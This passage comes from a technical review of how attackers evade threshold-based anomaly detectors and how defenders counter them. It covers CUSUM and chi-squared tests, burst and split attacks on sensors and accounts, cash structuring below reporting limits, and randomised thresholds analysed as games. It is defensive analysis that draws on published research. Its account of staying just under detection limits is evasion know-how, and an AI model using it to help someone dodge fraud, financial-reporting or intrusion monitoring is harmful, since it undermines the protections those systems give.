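| CUSUM, allowance 1, threshold 2.52 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 103 | 1,003 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, threshold 4.77 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 55 | 505 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.25, threshold 8.01 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 33 | 258 |

The stateless detector is the best of the four against a single burst and the worst against attacks lasting ten steps or more. A defender can't keep reducing a CUSUM's allowance, because if the model's predictions are consistently off by 0.3 standard deviations, an allowance of 0.25 will keep raising false alarms.

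These totals also assume that the attacker can cancel the noise. An attacker who can only add to the natural readings has to leave a margin for random variation. According to the same tables, adding 0.5 per step to noisy readings sets off the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 after 38 steps on average, by which time the attacker has injected 19 units. Adding 0.25 per step sets it off after 139 steps on average, with 35 units injected.

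### Bursts, pauses and split attacks

CUSUM limits total harm well, but some harm depends on the size of a single burst. If a CUSUM has a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5, an attacker can inject 5.5 units at once, wait ten steps for the sum to fall back to zero, and repeat this indefinitely. This averages 0.5 per step, the same as a steady injection at the allowance. But if harm grows with the square of the deviation, as it roughly does when excess current heats a wire, each burst does eleven times as much harm as the steady injection does over the same eleven steps.

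Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, study attacks that switch on and off to evade a CUSUM detector, which adds up how much more likely each reading is under attack than in normal operation. The sum rises on average while the attack is on and falls while it is off, so the attacker has to keep the active periods short enough, and the pauses long enough, for the sum to stay below the threshold. If the attack only shifts the average of normally distributed data, their formula implies that it can be active less than half of the time, whatever the threshold. They note that an attacker who doesn't control the noise can keep the sum down only on average, so any active period may still set off the alarm.

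An attacker can also make small injections over a long period. If a CUSUM is built to detect a shift of a certain size, a shift half that large adds nothing to its sum on average. In the worked example, the allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, so an attacker can add 0.5 standard deviations per step without making the sum drift upwards.

Their countermeasure runs two more tests alongside CUSUM. One is a stateless test for sudden bursts. The other checks whether the last 80 scores have their usual distribution, which helps against small, lasting shifts. They simulated a small power grid with 23 meters and counted an attack as missed if 50 steps passed without an alarm. When the attack was on for one step in four, the combined detector missed considerably fewer attacks than CUSUM alone, but only when the defender set the thresholds high enough for false alarms to be rare.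 It also missed far fewer of the small, persistent attacks. It detected ordinary attacks slightly more slowly, because each added test brings its own false alarms and the defender has to raise CUSUM's threshold to compensate. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the two new tests, so the results don't show how much damage an attacker who did adapt could do without raising an alarm.

Attackers can also spread the harm across totals that the detector tracks separately. A counter that resets every hour allows a full quota just before the hour and another just after. Password guessers can multiply their allowance by guessing from many addresses or against many accounts. Under the OWASP limit, an attacker who targets 1,000 accounts gets 2.4 million attempts a day.

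Suppose a defender runs a separate CUSUM with a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5 on each of 100 accounts. An attacker who splits the attack across all of them can inject 55 units into each over 100 steps, or 5,500 in total. Together, the 100 detectors raise a false alarm about every five steps, compared with every 465 steps for a single detector. To restore the single-detector rate, the defender has to raise each threshold to about 9.6, which lets the attacker inject nearly 6,000 units across the accounts.

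If the defender instead adds up the residuals of all the accounts and runs one CUSUM on the result, the attacker gets much less. When the noise in different accounts is independent, much of it cancels out, and the total varies only ten times as much as a single account. The pooled CUSUM therefore allows 550 units. On its own, though, it would let the attacker put all 550 into one account, so the defender needs both kinds of sum. (AI monitors that read whole sessions instead of single messages come up in a later section.)

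Pooling events works only if the defender knows which ones belong together. An attacker who opens accounts under different names, or pauses until the detector no longer counts earlier events, can again do as much damage as the threshold allows.

### Harm that the score does not measure

When a detector combines many sources, some harmful changes may hardly affect its score, unlike in the cases so far, where every unit of harm increased it. Urbina and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which an attacker who controls every sensor and all the control equipment can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant into any state.

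Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, looked for less extreme cases in data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. The data were used in four prediction tasks, to assess the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, while a detector checked whether the channels were consistent with one another. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel and raised false alarms on 3.18% of normal cycles, so it looked good by the usual measures.

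They then audited combinations of a task and one to four channels under the attacker's control. On 64.7% of them, the detector was blind to first order, meaning the attacker could make a small change that shifted the prediction but, to a first approximation, left the detector's residual the same. Random corruption seldom produces such a change because the readings have to change in just the right proportions, which an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate.

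Chebolu and colleagues measure the danger by Γ, the smallest change in the residual that an attacker must cause per unit of harm. If the detector raises an alarm when the residual's length exceeds √α, a small attack that starts from a residual near zero can do harm of about √α/Γ without raising an alarm. This is the chi-squared result with 1/Γ as the constant. When Γ is zero, lowering the threshold gives no protection to first order.

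A detector can protect some predictions much better than others, because the value of Γ depends on which prediction the attacker wants to change. For one pair of channels, which measure temperature and vibration, Γ varied almost a thousandfold across the four tasks. The best attack through those channels moved the accumulator prediction about 160 times as far as the cooler prediction.

The 64.7% figure describes one detector, which reduced 85 features of the data to an eight-dimensional residual, and is not the share of attacks that succeed. With all 85 dimensions, none of the audited combinations was blind, nor were any of those tested on two neural-network detectors. First-order blindness is also a poor guide to how a detector responds to large changes. About half of the attacks carried out through one or two channels in the directions with the lowest Γ still set off an alarm. Another test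 started with 680 cases where the prediction was correct and no alarm had sounded. In 94 of them, the researchers found attacks that made the equipment look healthier than it was without raising an alarm.

Adding a direct check on the right source can remove a blind spot. In a second dataset, on crop yields, an attacker could control any of 31 combinations of five sources, and six of those combinations had a harmful blind spot. An independent check on fertilizer data reduced the six to two, and a further check on acreage removed the remaining two.

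### Giving each sensor its own threshold

A defender with many sensors can also reduce an attack's impact by dividing false alarms differently among them. Suppose 100 sensors each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 steps, so that the defender gets one every 100 steps overall. With normally distributed noise, each threshold is 3.9 standard deviations. If an attack on one sensor would do much more damage than an attack on any other, the defender can let that sensor raise half of the false alarms while keeping the total the same. Its threshold then falls 28%, to 2.8 standard deviations, while the other thresholds rise by only 4%.

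An attacker will respond to the defender's choice of thresholds by looking for another attack. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds to it. The defender sets a threshold for each sensor, balancing false alarms against damage. The attacker, who knows all the thresholds, then picks the attack that does the most damage without raising an alarm.

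The detector predicts each sensor's reading from the readings of the other sensors and raises an alarm if any difference exceeds that sensor's threshold. The attacker can alter up to a fixed number of sensors and tries to push the reported value of a critical one as far as possible, for instance to make a reactor seem cooler than it is so that the controller heats it further. This is harder than altering one sensor in isolation because the false temperature also feeds into the predictions for other sensors, and may trigger an alarm at a sensor the attacker hasn't altered.

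Ghafouri and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard, but standard optimization software can still solve many cases. When the predictions are linear, they write the attack as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables for which sensors to alter. For neural networks, they repeatedly approximate the network with a linear model, change the attack slightly, and check that the real detector raises no alarm. They report that these attacks were extremely effective against detectors with ordinary thresholds.

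They then search for better thresholds with a heuristic algorithm, which doesn't guarantee the best possible ones. They report that the new thresholds significantly reduced the impact of stealthy attacks without an appreciable increase in false alarms. The defender needs to know which sensors are critical and how many the attacker can control, but doesn't need to keep the thresholds secret, having chosen them on the assumption that the attacker will know them.

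## Does staying just below the threshold leave a trace of its own?

A bank in the United States must file a report with the Treasury whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report is a record for investigators to search, not an accusation. Someone with $27,000 to hide can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Each deposit is below the threshold, but three deposits of $9,000 may themselves look odd.

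### Splitting cash deposits

US law makes this kind of avoidance a crime called structuring. The Treasury's financial crimes office (FinCEN) and four banking regulators define it as making cash transactions to evade the report, in any amount, at any number of banks, on any number of days (*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, 2025). A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 a day because that is what the shop takes in commits no offence, but someone who splits up legal savings to avoid the report does.

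Since a 1994 change in the law, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement, not that the defendant acted willfully, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the defendant structured the transactions while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

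Banks report suspected structuring in a second report, on suspicious activity. A bank has to file one if the transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the cash report. The law sets no numerical threshold for suspicion, and each bank adapts its monitoring to its own customers, products and locations, so a customer can't look up how many $9,000 deposits would look suspicious. The minimum amount varies with the offence, from zero for abuse by the bank's own insiders to $25,000, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, which also reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the limits for both kinds of report.

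In some places the reporting threshold for cash is much lower. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order runs from September 2026 to March 2027. FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report transactions that customers appear to have split to stay under $1,000, because it expects evaders to adjust to the lower threshold.

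### Bunching

When many people avoid the same limit, the amounts they report pile up just below it and thin out just above it. Economists call this bunching. It is visible because the distribution of incomes, revenues or deposits is normally smooth, so a sudden drop at a limit set by law has no innocent explanation.

The economist Justin McCrary proposed a standard test for such a drop in 2008. He wanted to help researchers who study a rule by comparing people just above and just below its cut-off, a comparison that fails if people can choose their side. The test has three steps:

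1. Sort the observations into narrow bins, none of which straddles the limit.
2. Fit a smooth line to the heights of the bins, separately on each side, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the limit.
3. Extend both lines to the limit, take the logarithm of the ratio between their heights there, and divide it by its standard error. If the true distribution is smooth, the result will rarely be further from zero than 2.

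A crude version of the test uses one bin on each side of the threshold. Suppose a bank would normally see 400 cash deposits between $9,500 and $10,000 and another 400 between $10,000 and $10,500. If 100 customers reduce their deposits to get under $10,000, the counts become 500 and 300. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.51 and its standard error is 0.07, so the drop is seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If only ten customers do this, the counts are 410 and 390, and the drop is 0.7 standard errors, too small for the test to detect.

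The test can also mislead when the limit is a round number. People often deposit round sums, and a deposit of exactly $10,000 doesn't trigger a report, so some of the deposits at that amount will be harmless. A careful analyst would compare the number of deposits at $10,000 with the numbers at $8,000 and $9,000.

### Spanish firms below €6 million

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, a working paper later published in a journal, measured bunching among Spanish firms. Spain's tax authority has a special unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on both sides of this limit face the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and they are better qualified. The data covered 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

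They estimated how many firms had moved below the limit, rather than testing for a jump there. They fitted a curve to the histogram of revenues, leaving out the part around €6 million, to estimate what the distribution would have been without the special unit. The excess below the limit equalled the number of firms that would normally fall within a €94,000 range of revenue. They interpret this as an average cut of €94,000 in reported revenue, or about 1.6%, across the firms near enough to benefit, including those that did nothing. The firms that did respond cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

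The pile was spread out, beginning at about €5.7 million, perhaps because a firm with a few large sales has to report each one in full or hide it completely. The estimates also imply that there was no gap above the limit, since about two thirds of the firms expected just above €6 million were still there.

Bunching also showed which rules firms cared about. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms clearly tried to stay below the audit threshold, but they found no bunching at the revenue limit for a small-business tax rate that was five percentage points lower. Bunching at the audit threshold was stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where auditors can check the seller's records against the buyer's.

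### Why bunching exposes a crowd better than a culprit

The same estimates show how weak this evidence is against any one firm. The excess equals the number of firms normally found in a €94,000 range of revenue. Spread over the €300,000 below the limit, that is about 31% more firms than normal. So roughly one firm in four between €5.7 million and €6 million was there because of the limit, and an auditor who accused them all would be wrong about the other three. In the bank example, 400 of the 500 customers just below $10,000 are innocent, even though the test leaves no doubt that some customers are deliberately staying below that amount.

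Bunching doesn't show how a firm got below the limit, either. The firm may have hidden revenue or turned down business. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms just below the limit reported higher spending on materials and lower wages, relative to revenue, than firms just above it. Overstating materials and understating wages both save tax, and firms that had merely produced less would not show this combination. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez caution that the pattern doesn't prove what caused it, but it suggests that at least some firms were evading tax. A defender can likewise use bunching to decide where to look more closely.

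Someone who repeatedly stays just below a threshold becomes easier to detect. Suppose one in twenty of a typical customer's cash deposits falls between $9,000 and $10,000. One such deposit is unremarkable, but the chance of six in a row is one in 64 million if the deposits are independent. A shop with steady takings of $9,500 a day will make the same six deposits legitimately, because its deposits are not independent. FinCEN therefore says that deposits near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. A Treasury official quoted in Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* called the time and expense of reporting structuring data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

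### Too few alarms

An attacker who controls everything the detector sees can leave a different trace by triggering too few alarms. Suppose noise alone should set off the detector on 1% of steps. The probability of no alarms in 500 steps is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A defender who sees 500 steps without an alarm therefore has good reason to suspect a zero-alarm attack or a broken detector.

Detecting an attacker by the absence of false alarms takes time. If false alarms come once every T steps on average, the probability of N steps without one is about e^(−N/T), which falls below 1% only after nearly 5T steps. With one false alarm an hour, that is about five hours. With one a month, it is about five months. Reducing false alarms to spare the staff therefore also makes silence less informative. In the water-treatment testbed of Urbina and colleagues, the CUSUM detector raised a false alarm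 every 170 minutes on average, and the attacks on the tank lasted about 40 minutes. If false alarms arrive at random, 79% of ordinary 40-minute periods contain none, so counting alarms would not have revealed these attacks.

Checking for a lack of false alarms also works only where the attacker replaces the noise that causes them. On the login server, honest users still set off about 1,000 false alarms a day whatever the password guessers do, and an address that never raises an alarm looks like almost every other address.

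An attacker can avoid this absence of alarms by using the hidden attack from the previous section, which raises alarms at the normal rate and does as much damage.

### Testing whether the scores look random

Attackers who keep the alarm rate normal can still produce scores in an abnormal order. The detector in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2021) runs two tests on how the chi-squared score z changes from one step to the next.

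The first test counts how often the score moves by more than a set amount, chosen so that noise alone would do this at a known rate, for instance on 20% of steps. The second test counts how often the score switches between rising and falling. For independent readings, this should happen two thirds of the time, whatever the distribution of the noise. Three successive values can come in six equally likely orders, and the score switches direction in the four where the middle value is the highest or lowest.

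Each test keeps a running average of its count and reports an attack if that average is more than three standard deviations above or below the expected rate. With a memory of about 100 steps, the formulas allow the share of large changes to vary between roughly 11% and 29%, and the share of switches between 58% and 76%. A longer memory narrows these ranges but makes the tests slower to respond.

Bonczek and Bezzo tried their detector on a simulated ground vehicle with speed and heading sensors. They designed two attacks to evade three other detectors: the stateless chi-squared test, a CUSUM, and an earlier detector of their own that checks the signs of the residuals. All three kept raising alarms at their normal rates during both attacks. The new detector's size test caught the first attack, which bunched the scores together unnaturally, but its sign test did not. Only the sign test caught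 the second attack, which kept the sizes normal but made the scores follow a pattern. Bonczek and Bezzo call these attacks primitive examples, and neither was designed to evade the new tests.

### What it costs to pass these tests too

Bonczek and Bezzo also show that an attacker who knows both tests would have to track the two running averages, as the detector does. When the share of large changes nears its upper bound, the attacker must keep the next score close to the last one. When the share nears its lower bound, the attacker must make the next score jump. The attacker manages the switches in the same way. This requires much the same inside knowledge as a zero-alarm attack.

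They did not measure how much the tests would reduce the damage this attacker could do. As built, the reduction may be small, because the tests count large changes without limiting their size. If the expected rate is 20%, an attacker can raise the score as high as they like on one step in ten. The jump up and the return make two large changes in ten steps, which matches the expected rate. Smaller moves in between can supply the right number of switches. An operator who looked at the scores themselves would notice the spikes.

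A defender can do better by checking the whole distribution of the scores as well as their order. With two sensors, normally distributed noise and a threshold set for one false alarm in 100 steps, a zero-alarm attacker can inject a residual of about 3 standard deviations at every step. An attacker who wants the scores to look natural can draw them at random from the distribution they have without an attack, then point each residual in the most harmful direction. No test that uses only the scores can detect this, but the residuals now average 1.25 standard deviations, so in a linear system the attacker does about 41% of the damage of a zero-alarm attack. With a threshold set for one false alarm in 10,000 steps, that share falls to 29%, because only the zero-alarm attacker can use the higher threshold to inject larger residuals.

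But a defender who looks at the residuals as well as the scores can easily spot residuals that all point the same way. To pass every test on the residuals, the attacker has to make them average zero. The attacker can do this by reversing the sign of each natural residual. Normally distributed noise is symmetrical, so the reversed residuals look just as random as the real ones, yet they push the detector's model the wrong way at every step. The table compares the three attackers on a tank, where every error persists.

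| What has to look normal | Error built up over 1,000 steps (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as long as no alarm sounds | about 3,000 |
| The scores | about 1,250 |
| The residuals themselves | typically about 60 |

The last attacker does 98% less damage because errors in random directions mostly cancel out. This attacker also can't choose whether the tank overflows or runs dry. A real test on 1,000 readings would allow slightly more damage, since it would often miss a steady drift of 0.05 standard deviations per step, which adds 50 units. In an unstable plant, even errors that average zero can grow without limit, so the attacker may only have to wait longer.

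## Does a randomised threshold help?

A defender who picks the threshold at random can publish everything about the detector except the current draw. The attacker then can't aim just below the threshold, and has to choose between a mild attack that stays below every possible threshold and a stronger one that stays below only some.

### A game with two thresholds

Lisý and colleagues model this choice as a game in which the defender and the attacker each pick a threshold. The attacker then makes the strongest attack that would go undetected at the threshold they picked. The alarm sounds if the attacker's threshold is higher than the defender's.

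As with the password guesser in the first section, the attacker gains more from a stronger attack if it goes undetected, and receives a fixed penalty if it is detected. The attacker can also choose not to attack and gain nothing. The defender loses from false alarms and from missed attacks, some of which come from people who adapt to the detector and some from people who ignore it.

Suppose the reward equals the number of login attempts per second, the penalty is 2, and the defender can set the threshold at 4 or 8. If the defender always uses 8, the attacker attacks at 8 and earns 8. If the defender instead uses 4 with probability q, an attack at 4 still passes every time and earns 4, while an attack at 8 earns on average

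8(1 − q) − 2q = 8 − 10q.

This equals 4 when q is 0.4. So if the defender draws 4 at least 40% of the time, the attacker does no better at 8 than at 4. (At exactly 40% the two are tied, and the defender can break the tie by drawing 4 slightly more often.)

The mixture produces more false alarms than always using a threshold of 8. If a threshold of 4 produces 1,000 false alarms a day and a threshold of 8 produces 100, the mixture produces 460 on average. Always using 4 would hold the attacker to the same intensity but produce all 1,000. The mixture never catches this attacker, who stays at 4. It works only by giving stronger attacks a lower expected payoff.

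### Committing first

Once the attacker has settled on attacking at 4, the defender has a reason to set the threshold at 8 every day, since this would cause fewer false alarms and let through no more harm. An attacker who expects the defender to do this will sometimes attack at 8.

Game theorists analyse such situations with two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at the same time and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits to a strategy and reveals it before the other responds. Here the defender commits to the probabilities but keeps each draw secret.

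Suppose 500 false alarms are as bad for the defender as one unit of undetected attack, so that the extra false alarms from a threshold of 4 instead of 8 are as bad as 1.8 units. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker attacks at 8 on 22.5% of occasions. The lower threshold then prevents an average of 1.8 units of undetected attack (22.5% of 8), which equals the harm from its extra false alarms, so the defender has no reason to prefer either threshold.

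| Defender's choice | Attack intensity | Undetected harm, on average | False alarms a day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 4 on 40% of days, no commitment | 4, sometimes 8 | 4.2 | 460 | 5.1 |
| 4 on 40% of days, with commitment | 4 | 4.0 | 460 | 4.9 |

Most of the saving comes from randomising the threshold, and commitment adds a little more. A defender can commit by publishing the probabilities and having software draw the threshold, so that an analyst can't choose 8 instead.

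Randomising over more thresholds helps further. To keep an attack at intensity t from earning more than 4, the chance of an alarm must be at least (t − 4)/(t + 2), which is 14% at 5, 25% at 6, 33% at 7 and 40% at 8. The defender can meet these targets by drawing a threshold of 4 on 14% of days, 5 on 11%, 6 on 8%, 7 on 7% and 8 on the other 60%. If false alarms fall by the same proportion with each step up from 4 to 8, this mixture raises about 300 false alarms a day instead of 460. Lisý and colleagues prove that the exact optimum needs infinitely many thresholds in some games, but they show that a fairly coarse grid comes close.

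### Results on real ROC curves

Lisý and colleagues solved the game for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. They assumed equal numbers of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers, a penalty of 2 and a maximum reward of 10. They compared each mixture of thresholds with the best fixed threshold, chosen to account for adaptive attackers.

Across 34 curves besides the two described in detail, randomising the threshold with commitment lowered the defender's cost by 5% to 20%, with an average of 15%. Without commitment, the reduction was 0.5% to 14%, with an average of 9%. In the two detailed cases, the best fixed threshold was only slightly better than the one from the usual cost rule, which doesn't account for adaptive attackers, so randomising helped more than choosing a better fixed threshold.

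The mixtures included some very low thresholds. In one example, 54% of the time the defender used the threshold that was best against non-adaptive attackers, but 13.5% of the time the defender used one that flags just under 80% of harmless events. The attacker responded by cutting the attack's intensity by more than half. But averaged over all draws, that low threshold alone would flag about one in ten harmless events, which few security teams could handle.

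The gain therefore depends on how much loss false alarms cause. In the two-threshold example, the mixture beats a fixed threshold of 8 only if the extra false alarms from using 4 cause a loss of less than 10 units. If the loss is greater, the defender should always use 8. The 15% average applies to the false-alarm losses that Lisý and colleagues chose, and a defender whose false alarms cause greater losses should expect a smaller gain.

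Mixing only two thresholds was enough to reduce the cost substantially. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 20, the defender could draw the low threshold less often. At penalties of 5 or more, the defender could make the attacker give up altogether by drawing the lowest threshold often enough.

Their analysis also undermines an older use of mixing. When an ROC curve dips, textbooks advise the defender to replace the threshold at the dip with a random mixture of one threshold on each side, which catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. This works if attackers ignore the detector. An adaptive attacker facing a threshold of 6 attacks at 6, but one facing a mixture of 4 and 8 attacks at 4 or 8, depending on the probabilities. If the defender draws 4 only 20% of the time, the attacker chooses 8, which earns 6.4 on average, compared with 4 for an attack at 4. The mixture may therefore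 make attacks worse, because the attacker earned only 6 against the original threshold.

### Why the best defence can be a mixture of thresholds

A defender could also randomise among other kinds of rule. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any classifier and still found that thresholds are enough. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible events, and a classifier can flag any subset of them, so the number of possible classifiers is enormous.

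In their argument, both sides' payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the chance that each event gets flagged. In equilibrium, the attacker is indifferent among the attacks they use, so an attack with a higher reward must also carry a higher chance of an alarm. The defender can easily produce this pattern by choosing at random among several thresholds on the reward, because an event worth 8 to the attacker exceeds every threshold that an event worth 5 exceeds, and possibly others.

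The threshold in this result applies to the attacker's gain from an event, which may differ from how unusual the event looks. For password guessing the two are nearly the same, since more attempts per second are both more useful and more unusual. But a card payment can be unusual because of its time and place and still be worth little to a thief.

The result depends on a game in which the attacker keeps the reward even after an alarm and receives a fixed penalty for being detected. According to Dritsoula and colleagues, these payoffs fit malicious phone apps, which earn money before the store removes them, but not spam, which earns nothing if the filter stops it.

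Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, remove this restriction. The attacker's gain when undetected and loss when detected can be any functions of the event, and the defender may face several types of attacker without knowing which. For one type, the best chance of flagging an event is

(gain if undetected − G) ÷ (gain if undetected + loss if detected),

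or zero if this is negative. G is the average amount that the defender is willing to let the attacker earn. A lower G means less harm but more false alarms. With a gain of t, a loss of 2 and G equal to 4, this is the expression (t − 4)/(t + 2) from the password example. With several types of attacker, the defender computes the chance for each and uses the largest.

To put this into practice, the defender draws a single threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags every event whose assigned chance of being flagged is at least that large. An event with a chance of 0.4 is then flagged on 40% of draws. The complicated part is the function that assigns these chances.

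Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the rule with 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with an adaptive thief who gains the payment amount if undetected and nothing otherwise. A false alarm costs the bank a fixed fraction of the payment. The rule flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time when that fraction was 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it was 7.4%. By the formula, the thief can earn an average of about €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the second.

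No bank would block nine in ten honest payments of €700, but Roussillon and Loiseau present the example as an illustration. It uses only the payment amount, whereas a real system would also use other features. The example shows how strongly the answer depends on the assumed cost of a false alarm. Their method can learn the pattern of honest behaviour from data, but the defender still has to supply the attacker's gains and losses.

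A wrong guess about these can matter. Suppose the defender draws 4 on 40% of days, believing that the penalty is 2, when it is 0.5. An attack at 8 earns 4.6 on average, so the attacker chooses 8. The defender no longer deters the strong attack but catches it 40% of the time, so undetected harm averages 4.8. This is worse than the planned 4 but much better than the 8 that a fixed threshold of 8 allows.

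Commitment makes no difference in Roussillon and Loiseau's game because, apart from losses due to false alarms, the defender gains whatever the attacker loses. In the password example, the penalty of 2 hurts the attacker without benefiting the defender. If it did benefit the defender, the losses with and without commitment would both be 4.9.

### Randomised thresholds in control systems

Kung, Dey and Shi (2017), in *Optimal Stealthy Attack under KL Divergence and Countermeasure with Randomized Threshold*, propose the same defence for sensors that report over a network. They measure stealth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of the altered readings is from the normal one. They aim to give an attack of any size some chance of being detected. That chance has to be small for very small attacks, because ordinary noise would also exceed a threshold low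 enough to detect them.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) calculates the probability with which the defender of an industrial plant should draw each threshold. The defender draws a threshold at the start of each period and keeps it until the next. The attacker knows the plant, the detector and the possible thresholds, but not which one was drawn, and completes the attack within one period. An attacker who sets off the alarm gains nothing. The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants to damage, and assigns a probability to each possible target and to the possibility of no attack.

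Changing the threshold does not disturb the plant, because the detector is outside the plant's control loop. Some other defences of this kind switch sensors or inject test signals, which can make the plant run less well.

Randomising the threshold does not always help in this game either. An equilibrium with a randomised threshold exists only if moving from the second-highest threshold to the highest saves no more in false alarms than the expected damage from the attacker's best attack under the highest. If it saves more, the defender always uses the highest threshold.

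Umsonst and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system of four water tanks, with attacks lasting 1,000 steps of half a second. The thresholds corresponded to mean times between false alarms of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a million steps. They measured damage by the square of the deviation in a tank's level. With all four tanks equally likely as targets, the defender used these probabilities:

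| Mean time between false alarms (steps) | Probability of the draw | Damage of the strongest attack that passes, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 1.33 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2.00 |

The strongest attack in the last row does twice the damage of the one in the first but passes only half the time, so its average damage is 1. The attack in the second row does 1.33 times the damage and passes 75% of the time, which also averages 1. Whichever attack is chosen, the average damage is the same as under a fixed threshold with a false alarm every 1,000 steps, but the mixture raises a false alarm only about once in 3,750 steps.

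Compared with a fixed threshold that has the same false alarm rate, the mixture reduces the squared deviation by about 16% and the deviation itself by about 8%. These reductions are useful for a change of settings, but a detector with memory can achieve more. According to *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), the lasting deviation that a zero-alarm attacker can cause in a stable plant is √(α/b) times as large under the chi-squared test as under CUSUM. With two sensors, a false alarm rate of 1% and an allowance close to 2, this ratio is about 2.1, so switching to CUSUM roughly halves the deviation.

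An attacker who prefers big gambles can also use the strongest attack, which does double damage half the time, without lowering their average payoff. A defender whose tank overflows only at the double level may therefore prefer a lower fixed threshold.

Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that giving a detected attacker no payoff is a strong assumption that mostly favours the defender. They justify it by saying that operators of critical infrastructure have to respond quickly. In the tank example, a stateless detector would catch an attack that exceeds the threshold at its first step, leaving the operator about eight minutes to respond. In a plant where damage takes seconds, a detected attacker would keep most of the payoff.

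### Does the shape of the damage curve favour mixing?

Another argument for randomising the threshold applies even if the attacker always knows its current value. Urbina and colleagues plot attack impact against the mean time between false alarms, T. If this curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, the average impact at two points on it is lower than the impact at the average of the two times. A defender who alternates between the two corresponding thresholds would then suffer less damage on average than one who always uses the threshold that gives the average time.

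The chi-squared detector's curve has this shape with two sensors and normal noise, since the impact then grows as √(2 ln T). With one sensor, the curve can bend the other way only if harm grows with the square of the deviation and false alarms come more often than about once every 1.7 steps. No defender would run a detector with so many false alarms, so this exception hardly matters compared with the choice of average.

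Suppose the defender spends half the time at T = 100 and half at T = 10,000. In 20,000 steps, the low threshold raises about 100 false alarms and the high one raises about one. The average time between false alarms is therefore about 198 steps, rather than 5,050, the average of the two values of T. The table shows the residual, in standard deviations, that the attacker can inject at each step.

| Detector | Attack impact | Steps per false alarm |
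|---|---|---|
| Mixture, attacker knows each draw | 3.66 | 198 |
| Fixed, at the average time | 4.13 | 5,050 |
| Fixed, at the average alarm rate | 3.25 | 198 |
| Mixture, draw hidden and detection ends the attack | 3.03 | 198 |

The mixture allows less damage than the fixed threshold at the average time, but it raises 25 times as many false alarms. It allows 13% more damage than a fixed threshold with the same number of false alarms. Any mixture of thresholds for this detector also allows more damage than a fixed threshold with equally many false alarms, except where false alarms occur on more than about 60% of steps.

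The average rate is the right one for a defender who redraws the threshold for each event, account or fixed-length period, because staff have to deal with the total number of alarms. It also matches how Urbina and colleagues calculate the mean time between false alarms. Umsonst and colleagues average rates too, since they penalise false alarms in proportion to 1/T.

Averaging the times would be correct if the defender kept each threshold until the next false alarm and then drew again. The average wait would then be 5,050 steps. But the detector would spend 99% of its time at the high threshold, because each stay there lasts a hundred times as long. The average impact per step would therefore rise to 4.28, which is worse than the 4.13 under a fixed threshold. The 3.66 figure would apply only if the defender counted damage once per wait, regardless of its length.

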